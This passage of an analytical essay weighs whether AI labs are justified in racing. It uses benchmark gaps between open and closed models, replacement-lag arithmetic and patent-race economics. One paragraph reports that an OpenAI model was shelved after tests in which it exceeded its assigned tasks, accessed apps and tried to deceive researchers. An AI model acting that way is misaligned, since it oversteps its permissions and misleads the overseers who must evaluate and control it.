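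Vitalik Buterin bases his objection on a principle he learned partly from Alexander's own essays, that we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In one of those essays Alexander praised logical debate as a weapon "stronger in the hands of the good guys", unlike violence, which works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of what Alexander used to recommend. Its supporters reason that powerful AI is dangerous and they are the good guys, so they should build it first. He adds that in an ordinary conflict both sides may have good reason to think they are right.

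By that standard, the plan has a problem, because a Chinese lab could accept all of it and race against the Americans. Or suppose six labs each believe they are careful, but only two are. If all six follow the plan, the four careless labs also speed up, and chips and money help them as much as they help the careful ones.

A defender of Plan C could answer that Buterin has universalised the wrong rule, and that the right one is for companies to race only if they really are careful, can't get a general pause, and will stop at the brink. If every company that met those conditions followed this rule, the result might be good. Glover reports a similar argument from the philosopher David Lyons, who held that once an act's description includes everything relevant, asking "What if everyone did that?" gives the same answer as asking what happens if I do it. This defence is sound but limited, because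 labs can only follow the rule as they understand it, and a careless lab will often think it is careful.

The defender could also reject the test. Glover imagines a state that disarms during a nuclear stand-off because the world would be better if everyone disarmed. If it disarms alone, its enemies may destroy it. A rule that would be good if everyone followed it can be disastrous when others don't, and Alexander's argument is about what to do when others keep racing.

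A better answer may be for the defender to recommend instead that everyone "stop if the others stop." This rule passes Buterin's test, because everyone would stop if everyone followed it. Alexander does prefer a mutual pause to Plan C, so he can recommend the pause first, with racing as a fallback. But this makes sense only if careful companies actually offer to stop, and whether such an offer would work depends on their rivals.

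### Companies, employees and states

"Against SURA" lumps together the demands on companies, employees and countries, but "someone else will do it" is a different excuse for each.

A company can use this argument to excuse only what someone else would actually have done. If it releases a model in March and its rival would have released a similar one in June, the argument doesn't excuse releasing it three months early. Nor does it excuse building a more dangerous model than the rival would have built. A company also helps create its own replacements by training people who later found competitors and by showing investors that the work is profitable. It also has options that were not open to George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example who must decide whether to take a weapons research job that would otherwise go to someone else. For instance, a company can publicly offer to stop.

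An employee is more like George, since a lab that loses an engineer can usually hire another. The replacement may be worse, though, and a company that pays an engineer several million dollars presumably expects that. Alexander worries that careful companies will lose valuable people if their staff quit, which assumes that the companies can't easily replace them. An engineer who makes models more capable can't accept this argument and also say that his staying makes no difference because someone else would do his job. Being hard to replace might be a reason for a safety researcher to stay but for the engineer to leave. thezvi thinks that people who quit major labs and raise the alarm are clearly effective, so the engineer would also have to count what he could achieve by speaking out.

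A state has stronger grounds for refusing to stop alone. It acts for citizens who would have to live with a hostile power's victory, so if it stopped, it could fairly be accused of keeping its hands clean while others suffer the consequences. But it has the power to stop all the companies in its own territory at once, so the "someone else" in its excuse must be abroad. People in other countries also bear the risk from its AI without having voted for the government that allowed it, and the claim that a rival would have endangered them anyway can't justify that risk to them unless it is true.

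## How soon someone else would build it

Several groups measure how far the followers in AI trail the leaders, and most of their estimates fall between four and eight months. These estimates don't show how much later the world would reach the same capabilities if the leaders dropped out, because they measure the progress of followers who had leaders to follow.

### The measured gaps

Most of the measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States.

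Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind did not score significantly higher. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

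This method favours the follower, which counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of Epoch AI's re-estimates of the scores. When the researchers required the follower's central estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have recently risen by 14 points a year, which implies a gap of nearly seven months. The true gap may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

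Private tests made a large difference to the estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, trailed American models when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance, two of them not public, and found it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

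*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills. It reports tests of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The institute also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute therefore puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. It warns that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

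Amodei estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign that an American lead can shrink quickly. Amodei's estimate still held for cyber capabilities, though. A joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

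In cyber, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, according to the most recent figure, dated 16 October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Followers may be closer in everyday work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic its money.

The gaps between closed developers are much smaller. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to Epoch, 17 models had held first place since then by June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Rivals overtake the leading company less often than that, because some models are replaced by a newer one from the same company. The release dates show that OpenAI ended three of the six longest leads by replacing o1-mini with o1, o3-pro with GPT-5, and GPT-5 with GPT-5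 Pro. In some of the other changes of lead, the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

### Why a gap is not a replacement lag

A cyclist who rides just behind another is sheltered from the wind. If the leader pulls out, the follower has to face the wind and will probably slow down, so the distance between them is a poor guide to when the follower would have finished alone.

AI developers who trail the leaders benefit from the leaders' work in several ways. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how ideas leak out of leading companies through gossip, staff who change jobs, and rivals who piece together a method from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Even an announcement with few details helps rivals, because they learn that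 a result is possible and worth spending money on.

Followers also distil the leaders' models, which means training their own models on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) this way, and about 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability. Epoch AI judges, on evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation could let a follower use several times less computing power. If the leader stopped, followers could still copy the models it had already released, but there would be no better ones to copy.

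How easily followers can raise money also depends partly on the leaders. Investors put money into a second chatbot company because the first one found customers. If the leader had never shown that a much larger model was worth building, its rivals might have struggled to raise the money for one.

Closing the company could also speed up its followers, who might take over its staff, chips and customers. If the company only paused, it would keep most of these, so the lag depends partly on how it stops.

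### A worked example

Suppose a leader gains 15 index points a year, about the rate Epoch AI has measured since April 2024, and a single follower is four months, or five points, behind. If the leader stops now, how long does the follower take to reach the level the leader would have reached in 12 months?

That level is 15 points above the leader's current level and 20 points above the follower's. At 15 points a year, the follower gets there in 16 months, four months later than the leader would have, so the replacement lag equals the measured gap. But if the follower moves at only half speed without a leader, or 7.5 points a year, it needs 32 months and the lag is 20 months.

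In general, if the capability is T months ahead for the leader, the gap is g months, and the follower alone moves at a fraction s of its old speed, then

lag = (T + g)/s − T

With a gap of four months, this gives:

| Follower's speed after the leader stops | Lag, if the leader was 12 months away | Lag, if the leader was 36 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 4 months | 4 months |
| 80 per cent | 8 months | 14 months |
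| 50 per cent | 20 months | 44 months |

The result depends mostly on the assumed speed. Halving the gap to two months would cut the 20-month lag to only 16 months, while raising the follower's speed from 50 to 80 per cent would cut it to eight. The benchmarks measure the gap, g, fairly well, but nobody has measured the speed, s. It could exceed 100 per cent if the follower hired most of the leader's staff. At 120 per cent, the lag in the 12-month case would be about six weeks.

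The example also slightly overstates the lag, because it assumes the follower slows down immediately. If the follower kept its full speed until it caught up with the leader's last model, it would need 28 months in all, and the lag would be 16 months.

At the earlier figure of half a percentage point of risk per month, a four-month delay reduces risk by two points. A 20-month delay reduces it by ten, which equals the entire safety advantage in the example used to test whether a developer should take part. A developer that uses the measured four-month gap as its replacement lag could therefore be understating the risk added by taking part by a factor of five.

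The value of s probably depends on who stops. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google could still learn from and compete with each other, and both have plenty of chips. Their speed might hardly change, and the lag might be a few weeks or months. If every American developer stopped, Chinese companies would lose the models they distil and most of the research they follow. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it couldn't follow closely, which implies that this loss would have a large effect.

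### Discoveries made twice

The history of science offers some support for a short lag, because people often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, somebody is likely to combine them. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in 1961. He argued that even when only one person is known to have made a discovery, others would usually have made it too if they hadn't stopped on learning that someone had got there first. If he was right, lists of repeated discoveries understate how often someone else would have made the same discovery.

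But discoveries described as "simultaneous" can be many years apart. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, whereas Charles Darwin had worked out natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea in 1858. Both cases support the claim that someone else would get there eventually, but only the telephone supports the claim that they would get there soon. If it would take someone else 20 years longer to build AGI, that would be an excellent reason to stop.

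These lists also leave out the times when nobody else was close. More recently, Michaël Bikard has found paired discoveries systematically by looking for papers that later scientists habitually cite together. This works better than searching through histories, but it still covers only discoveries that at least two teams made, so we can't use it to estimate how often one team's absence would have caused a long delay.

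In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several companies had similar models within months, some trained with several times less computing power. The first really capable open-weight one, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek's engineers knew that OpenAI's approach had worked, so their success shows that companies can follow quickly. It would be evidence of independent discovery only if they had already been pursuing the same approach before o1 appeared.

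GPT-4 took longer to match. According to the same analysis, more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's largest Llama 3, equalled it. Companies had a reason to try, since ChatGPT's popularity had already made the demand clear. The difference between four months and more than a year suggests that the lag varies a good deal with the type of advance. A new training method can spread quickly if it needs little extra computing power, while a much larger model requires chips and money that few companies have.

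### Who could afford to take over

Computing power is widely available for some uses and highly concentrated for others. Epoch's researchers found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. Chinese companies can rent chips through the cloud, and smugglers bring others into China. So once a capability exists, it soon becomes hard to keep from anyone.

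Reaching a new capability first is far more expensive than reaching it later. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. AI companies use most of this computing for experiments, many of which fail, and much less for final training. A follower that learns which experiments worked can skip some of the others. Without a leader, it would have to run more of them itself on a much smaller budget. This is the best reason to think that s could be well below one for companies outside the leading group.

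According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a weekly Japanese news roundup, Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised about $93.5 billion, and seven companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia invested about $26 billion more. Hardly any newcomer could raise that much. But Google also builds competing models, and Nvidia would sell Anthropic's share of the chips to another company if Anthropic dropped out. The concentration of chips and capital therefore does little to lengthen the lag if only one leading company leaves. It matters much more if they all leave, because their replacements would have to come from the companies with a tenth of the computing power.

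Epoch AI doubts that the gap between the US and China will narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's weaker chip industry. It is much less sure about the years after that. A long halt by every American developer would therefore give China time to build the chips it now lacks, and its progress might be slow at first and then speed up.

### Two models that developers held back

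Developers have sometimes finished a model and then not released it, which lets outsiders see how soon a rival produced a comparable one.

Anthropic held back its first Claude in spring 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT six to nine months later. So someone else did release a comparable chatbot fairly soon, which fits the argument.

Yet this case is weak evidence of how long rivals would have needed to build Claude's capabilities, because OpenAI already had similar ones. According to Epoch AI's list of models, a version of GPT-3.5, the family behind ChatGPT, was on sale to software developers from 15 March 2022. Anthropic mainly held back a convenient product for the public. That may still have mattered a great deal, since ChatGPT's popularity set off the rush of investment, and an earlier Claude might have set it off months sooner. If so, Anthropic's restraint delayed the rush, even though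 a rival soon released a similar product. If The Atlantic is right that OpenAI hurried because of rumours about Anthropic's chatbot, the delay would have been longer had Anthropic never built the model.

OpenAI shelved a more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, when its competitors were much closer. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* on 29 September that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. In tests, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive the researchers.

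Rivals soon released new models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, in late October, according to *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, a Russian news report. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* dates Carbon's release to 10 November, so the October score may have come from an early version. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about six weeks after the news from OpenAI. It scored 65, against 60 for Carbon and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that it had taken the lead.

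OpenAI was selling its own successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November, seven weeks after the news. OpenAI claimed that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional tasks, at 5 per cent of the cost. FORSMILE cautions that OpenAI chose the conditions for this comparison, which left out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had handed over to a backup model.

Customers who wanted something better than GPT-6 Astra therefore waited a few weeks at most. That supports the claim that withholding one release makes little difference to what is on the market, at least when three companies are this close. But it doesn't show that a rival matched GPT-6.1 Astra within six weeks. OpenAI published no score for that model on the Artificial Analysis index, so Fable 5.2 might have been better or worse.

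The shelving also came too late to show what rivals would do without OpenAI. Large models take months to develop, so Google and Anthropic must have been working on theirs well before September. OpenAI itself kept releasing models. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, a tally in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 12 new models from four American companies between 7 October and 18 November, three of them from OpenAI. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) adds that OpenAI could use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra to train later models, so the company kept most of what it had learned despite cancelling the release.

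In both cases the developer kept working at the frontier, so its rivals never had to make progress without its work to copy. Training pauses might come closer to testing how fast rivals would progress alone, but only if the pauses last long enough for rivals to use up what they have already copied.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

It would be most useful to know how fast followers would progress without a leader, and restrictions on access offer one way to estimate this. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cyber and biology, only to verified organisations, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Anyone can pay to use the ordinary versions. If distillation matters a lot, followers should fall further behind in hacking than in general coding over the next year or so. Epoch's figures don't clearly show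 this yet. Followers trail by six to seven months in cyber, which is longer than the headline four months for overall capability but about the same as the six months on the stricter overall measure.

Researchers would also need to know when companies first reach a capability internally. They now mostly compare release dates, which depend on decisions about safety and marketing as well as technical progress. A leading company that waits six months to release a finished model looks six months less advanced than it is. Companies could give the internal dates to an outside auditor without revealing how their models work.

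Records of what each company was working on, and when, would help separate independent discovery from copying. If DeepSeek's engineers were already training reasoning models in the summer of 2024, o1 was less important to them than it seems. If they started the week after OpenAI announced o1, the four months before R1 are evidence of how fast DeepSeek could follow, but very little evidence of when it would have had the idea on its own. Similarly, staff records could help show whether employees carried ideas between companies, and the source of training data could help show whether one company distilled another's model.

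The best evidence would come from a leading developer stopping frontier training for a year or more, while researchers compared its rivals' spending, hiring and results with forecasts made beforehand. Researchers could then estimate how long one company's exit delays advanced AI, but not how long the delay would be if all the leading developers stopped together.

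## What one more competitor does to everyone's research speed

A developer that drops out delays advanced AI by the time others take to do the work it would have done, while one that joins brings it forward, partly through its own research and partly by changing how hard the others work. Economists have studied this since the 1970s with models of patent races, in which several firms pay for research, discovery depends partly on luck, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize.

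### Firms that ignore each other

In the simplest version, each firm has a fixed hazard rate, which is its chance per year of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. The hazard rates of independent firms add up, and the expected wait is one divided by the total. If each firm has a hazard rate of 0.1, three firms have a total of 0.3 and the expected wait is 3.3 years. A fourth raises the total to 0.4 and cuts the wait to 2.5 years.

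The fourth firm can truthfully say that someone else would have made the discovery, but its entry still brings the date forward by ten months on average. It wins one time in four, and in those cases the other three firms would have needed another 40 months on average. When another firm wins, the fourth has changed nothing. The average gain is therefore a quarter of 40 months, or ten months, calculated with the rule d = q × L from the test for taking part.

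### Paying before the race starts

Real firms choose how hard to work, and their choice depends on the competition. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for all its research at the start, as if it were building a laboratory. A firm that pays x gets a hazard rate of h(x), and it chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

h(x)V/(r + a + h(x)) − x

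Here V is the value of the prize, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future money, and a is the total hazard rate of its rivals. The fraction multiplying V is the firm's chance of winning, reduced because the money may take years to arrive.

If a firm and its one rival each have a hazard rate of 0.1, and the discount rate is also 0.1, the firm's research is worth 0.1/0.3, or 33.3 per cent of the prize. Raising its own hazard rate to 0.11 increases that to 35.5 per cent, a gain of 2.2 percentage points. Against three such rivals, the same improvement raises the value from 20 to 21.6 per cent, a gain of only 1.6 points. The extra research costs the same in both cases but earns less against three rivals, so the firm does less of it.

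Loury proved that once a race has at least two firms, each new entrant makes every firm spend less on research. Discovery still comes sooner, because four firms each doing slightly less research achieve more together than three did. This holds as long as firms don't overreact to small changes in each other's spending.

### Paying until somebody wins

A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed the timing of the payments and got the opposite result for each firm's effort. In their model, x is what a firm spends per year, and it stops spending as soon as anyone succeeds. Leaving aside a possible entry fee, each firm maximises

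(h(x)V − x)/(r + a + h(x))

Now every firm works harder as rivals join.

A firm that succeeds today collects V but gives up its place in the unfinished race. That place is worth a lot to a lone firm, because nobody can take the prize from it and succeeding next year would be nearly as good. It is worth very little to a firm with many rivals, because that firm would probably lose if the race continued. The firm with many rivals therefore gains more from winning now and is willing to spend more to improve its chances.

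Firms in Loury's model have this motive too, but the effect of a shorter race outweighs it. More rivals end the race sooner, which leaves less time for extra effort to succeed. Loury's firms pay for that effort up front, so a shorter race reduces its benefit but not its cost. When firms pay by the year instead, a shorter race reduces both in the same proportion.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let the yearly cost of a hazard rate h be c × h²/2, so that doubling the rate quadruples the cost. Let the prize be 0.3 × c and the discount rate 0.1. A firm's best choice then satisfies

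(0.3 − h)(0.1 + a) = h²/2

With n identical firms, a is (n − 1) × h. In the solution, a lone firm chooses a hazard rate of 0.165, while four firms choose 0.261 each. While the lone firm is still searching, its place in the race is worth 45 per cent of the prize, so success adds 55 per cent. With four firms, a place is worth 13 per cent and success adds 87 per cent. However many rivals it has, a firm never chooses a rate above 0.3, which is the rate it would choose if its place were worth nothing.

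The table compares this with Loury's model, using the same discount rate and a cost curve of the same shape. In Loury's model, the firm pays k × h²/2 once and the prize is 0.115 × k, which makes a lone firm work about equally hard in both models.

| Number of firms | Hazard rate per firm, paid up front | Expected wait | Hazard rate per firm, paid yearly | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.164 | 6.1 years | 0.165 | 6.1 years |
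| 2 | 0.165 | 3.0 years | 0.223 | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 0.151 | 2.2 years | 0.248 | 1.3 years |
| 4 | 0.139 | 1.8 years | 0.261 | 0.96 years |

When firms pay yearly, adding a fourth firm cuts the wait from 16.1 months to 11.5, a fall of 4.6 months. The newcomer's work alone would have cut it by 4.2 months, so the other three firms' reaction adds only about two weeks to the reduction. (If their reaction is counted before the newcomer's work, it accounts for 0.8 of a month.) When firms pay up front, the newcomer's work alone would have cut the wait by 6.2 months, but the other firms reduce their effort, which adds back 1.4 months.

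The two models differ on how rivals react to a newcomer, but the date moves earlier in both, and in both examples most of that shift comes from the newcomer's own work. Neither model supports a developer's claim that joining changes nothing.

It matters when the developer joins. In the yearly version, the second firm brings discovery forward by 46 months, ten times as much as the fourth. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a newcomer's victory is ten percentage points less likely to end in disaster than a rival's, and that each month of delay lowers the risk by half a point. The fourth firm wins a quarter of the time, which lowers the risk by 2.5 points, while the earlier date adds 2.3, so its entry slightly reduces the overall risk. The second firm wins half the time, which lowers the risk by 5 points, but the earlier date adds 23, so its entry increases the overall risk by 18 points.

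### When firms can see who is ahead

Luck matters a lot in these examples. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) studied a race where it matters less. *The Timing Of Innovation* (Reinganum, 1989) treats that race as a kind of auction in which firms bid dates and the earliest date wins.

Suppose a prize is worth $10 billion and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. A five-year project costs $3 billion and leaves a profit of $3.2 billion in today's money, while a two-year project costs $8 billion and leaves $0.3 billion. A lone firm would choose the five-year project. If an equally good rival appears, either firm can beat the other's slow plan with a faster one that still makes money, so they keep shortening their plans to about two years. When research is predictable, a second competitor can therefore make the project finish much sooner, but further competitors have little or no effect because the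 first two have already competed the profit away.

In all these models, firms choose their effort once, at the start. Reinganum criticised them as static in 1982, and let firms plan spending that varied over time. Later models also let firms watch each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) traces that work to Fudenberg and others in 1983 and to Harris and Vickers in 1985 and 1987.

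The economist Iain Cockburn explains the idea with a 1,500-metre race in *Risk and Return* (1999), a conference volume from Britain's Office of Health Economics. One of two equal runners gets a 20-metre start and can look over his shoulder. Whenever the other runner speeds up, the leader does too, so the runner behind can never catch him and may as well give up. The leader can then slow down, because nobody is chasing him.

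In the 1983 model, a small lead can be enough to make a rival drop out. But if the follower can leapfrog the leader, perhaps by making a breakthrough at an intermediate stage, both have reason to keep competing. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close together.

This means a new competitor's position matters as much as the number of competitors. A newcomer that draws level with the leaders may make everyone speed up, while one that starts two years behind may give up before the others react to it. A newcomer might even slow its rivals by pulling so far ahead that they abandon the race, but this should not much reassure someone worried about speed, because the newcomer would have to move very fast to get that far ahead.

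Cockburn adds that the runners in an Olympic final might saunter for three laps and then sprint. A competitor could therefore seem to have no effect on the pace of research for years, then have a large effect near the finish, when each competitor can see that others are close enough to win.

### Shared chips and shared discoveries

Loury also found that too many firms enter and that each spends more than would be best for the group, because each firm ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances of winning. His comparison counts an earlier discovery as a benefit, so the excess is larger if the discovery is dangerous.

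Duplication can also limit what a newcomer adds. In the models so far, a fourth firm brings its own resources, but a fourth AI lab may take chips and researchers from the other three. In the earlier example, each firm has a hazard rate of 0.1. If all the chips are already in use and quadrupling a firm's chips doubles its hazard rate, adding a fourth firm to the three and sharing the chips equally raises the total hazard rate by 15 per cent instead of 33. The date then comes forward by about five months instead of ten.

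Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, analysed a case where adding a competitor has no effect on research speed. Each firm can run several projects at once, and it profits only if no other firm succeeds, since two successful firms would undercut each other's prices. One more project then pays off only if every other project in the industry fails, whichever firms own them, so the industry runs the same number of projects with three firms as with four.

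This is the best theoretical support for the claim that one more competitor changes nothing. It holds only if existing firms cut their research by as much as the newcomer adds. That is plausible if they all depend on the same scarce chips, but less so if the newcomer raises money that investors would not have given to the others.

On the other hand, a newcomer can speed up its competitors' research without increasing their spending, because they learn from its results, as followers in AI learn from the leaders. None of the simple race models includes these spillovers.

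### How drug companies behaved

Economics textbooks often illustrate patent races with two drug companies. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested whether real drug companies behave that way. Ten companies, five American and five European, provided confidential records showing 20 years of spending on individual research programmes, such as the search for a particular type of antidepressant. Together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research.

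Cockburn compares the theory's predictions to the Klondike gold rush. News of gold should draw everyone at once, and each nugget a rival finds should leave fewer for the rest.

The rush is hard to identify because two companies may spend more in the same year without reacting to each other, for example because a university discovery has made the field more promising. To account for this, Cockburn and Henderson identified the 100 most cited life sciences papers each year as discoveries that might have prompted companies to spend more. Once they had also allowed for changes in demand, almost the only thing that predicted a company's spending on a programme was its own spending the year before. In OHE, Cockburn reports no correlation with rivals' spending, while he and Henderson call the correlation weak in their paper's abstract.

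To test whether successes used up the opportunities, they counted important patents per dollar of research, meaning those filed in two of the three main jurisdictions (the United States, Europe and Japan). A company whose rivals were 10 per cent more productive than average was about 2 per cent more productive itself, so rivals' discoveries seem to have helped rather than left less to find. A company's own breadth also helped. One with twice as many programmes as the narrowest companies was 20 per cent more productive.

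This is good evidence against the crudest picture of a race, in which each company matches every increase in its rivals' spending. It is weaker evidence about what happens when another competitor enters, because Cockburn and Henderson compared levels of spending and did not track new firms. They also looked only at discovery, not development, where companies may compete differently. Cockburn points out that firms may give up when a rival has too much of a head start, which might explain why the correlation was so weak. He also warns that ten firms may not be representative. Four pharmaceutical companies helped pay for the study, according to the record of the working paper, and the industry had an interest in the finding that its research wasn't wasteful.

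In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner studied disk drive manufacturers between 1971 and 1988 and found that those trailing the leader were the most likely to improve their drives. Each new generation of drives may have kept them trying by giving them another chance to overtake.

AI resembles disk drives in this respect, because developers release new models every few months and the leader changes often. It differs from drug research in two ways that probably make rivals react more strongly. The drug companies kept programmes at a steady level for three to five years, whereas an AI developer can move chips between projects within days. The drug companies could also win many separate prizes, while some people in AI believe the first developer to reach AGI will win nearly everything.

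### Which model fits AI developers

Computing is the main research cost, and AI developers pay for it in both ways. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses.

Anthropic commits to much of this spending long before it uses the chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters estimate that the company would spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80 per cent of this either can't be cancelled or is owed even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) notes that some agreements remain conditional, so the final bill could be lower than the largest estimates.

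These commitments fit Loury's model. If a rival reached AGI first, Anthropic would still owe the money.

But once an AI company has the chips, it still has to decide every day how to use them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The company runs its chips as a single pool and has more demand from customers than it can serve, so it gives up an hour of sales for each hour of research, even on a chip it has already paid for. It can stop losing those sales whenever it stops the research. Lee and Wilde's model describes this choice better.

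Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so during the first year or so a developer can respond to a new competitor mainly by moving chips from customers to research. Lee and Wilde's model fits that period better, and we should expect rivals to speed up. Over a longer period, each developer might order fewer chips in a crowded field, as Loury's model suggests. Developers have ordered far more as the field has grown, but this doesn't refute Loury, because they also expect a much larger prize than they did five years ago.

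A more serious problem with all the models that use constant hazard rates is that a firm that has searched for five years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. This is why the fourth firm in the fixed-effort example could win by an average of 40 months. But AI research builds on itself, and the leading developers are usually weeks or months apart. Suppose instead that three labs will each finish at a random moment in the same year. On average, the first will finish three months into the year. Adding a fourth lab reduces that to 2.4 months, so the newcomer's own work brings the date forward by only 18 days.

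In a close race like that, the other labs' reaction could easily matter more than the newcomer's own work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, isolates that reaction in a model of competing AI labs that share a risk of catastrophe. Each lab has its own chips and makes steady progress without lucky breakthroughs. With two labs, it takes 27.7 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. With three it takes 18 months, and with four it takes 14.6. The whole speedup comes from labs shifting computing power to research, which uses 11 per cent of their computing power with two labs, 50 per cent with three, and 95 per cent with four.

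Gan took the 18 months from a scenario and set the labs' eagerness to win so that three labs would match that figure. These figures therefore show how the reaction might work and don't estimate its size. They also depend on how Gan divides the danger among the labs. Under another assumption in the same paper, a fourth lab can make the others devote slightly less of their computing to research.

The chips a developer already has also limit how far it can react. If Anthropic's estimated two-thirds share were all research and rose to 95 per cent, Gan's formula implies that the journey would take 14.6 months instead of 16.5. If all the newcomer's rivals reacted this strongly, the date would come forward by about two and a half months, including the newcomer's own 18 days. Under the test for taking part, a fourth lab with a ten-point safety advantage and a one-in-four chance of winning can bring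 the date forward by up to five months before the harm outweighs the benefit.

On these rough numbers, such a lab can justify joining a close race. Joining would no longer be justified if the lab's arrival also persuaded investors to buy all the labs enough extra chips to save another three months, or if its safety advantage were less than half as large as it thought.

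## What one more competitor does to caution

A lab that joins the race may also make its rivals less careful. In the calculation for a fourth lab, the other three run the same risk of disaster whether or not it joins. But if its arrival leads them to take fewer precautions, it raises the risk of disaster whenever one of them wins.

Call the increase in the rivals' risk k. As before, r_o and r_u are the rivals' risk and the newcomer's, each month of delay saves v, and joining brings the date forward by d months. The newcomer wins with probability q, so joining lowers the total risk only if

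q × (r_o − r_u) > v × d + (1 − q) × k

In the close race, the fourth lab's safety advantage lowers the risk by 2.5 points, and the earlier date adds back 1.25. The remaining 1.25-point benefit disappears if k reaches 1.7 points, for example if the rivals' risk rises from 30 to 31.7 per cent. A fairly small loss of caution among the other three labs would therefore cancel the benefit.

### Giving up safety for speed

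Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

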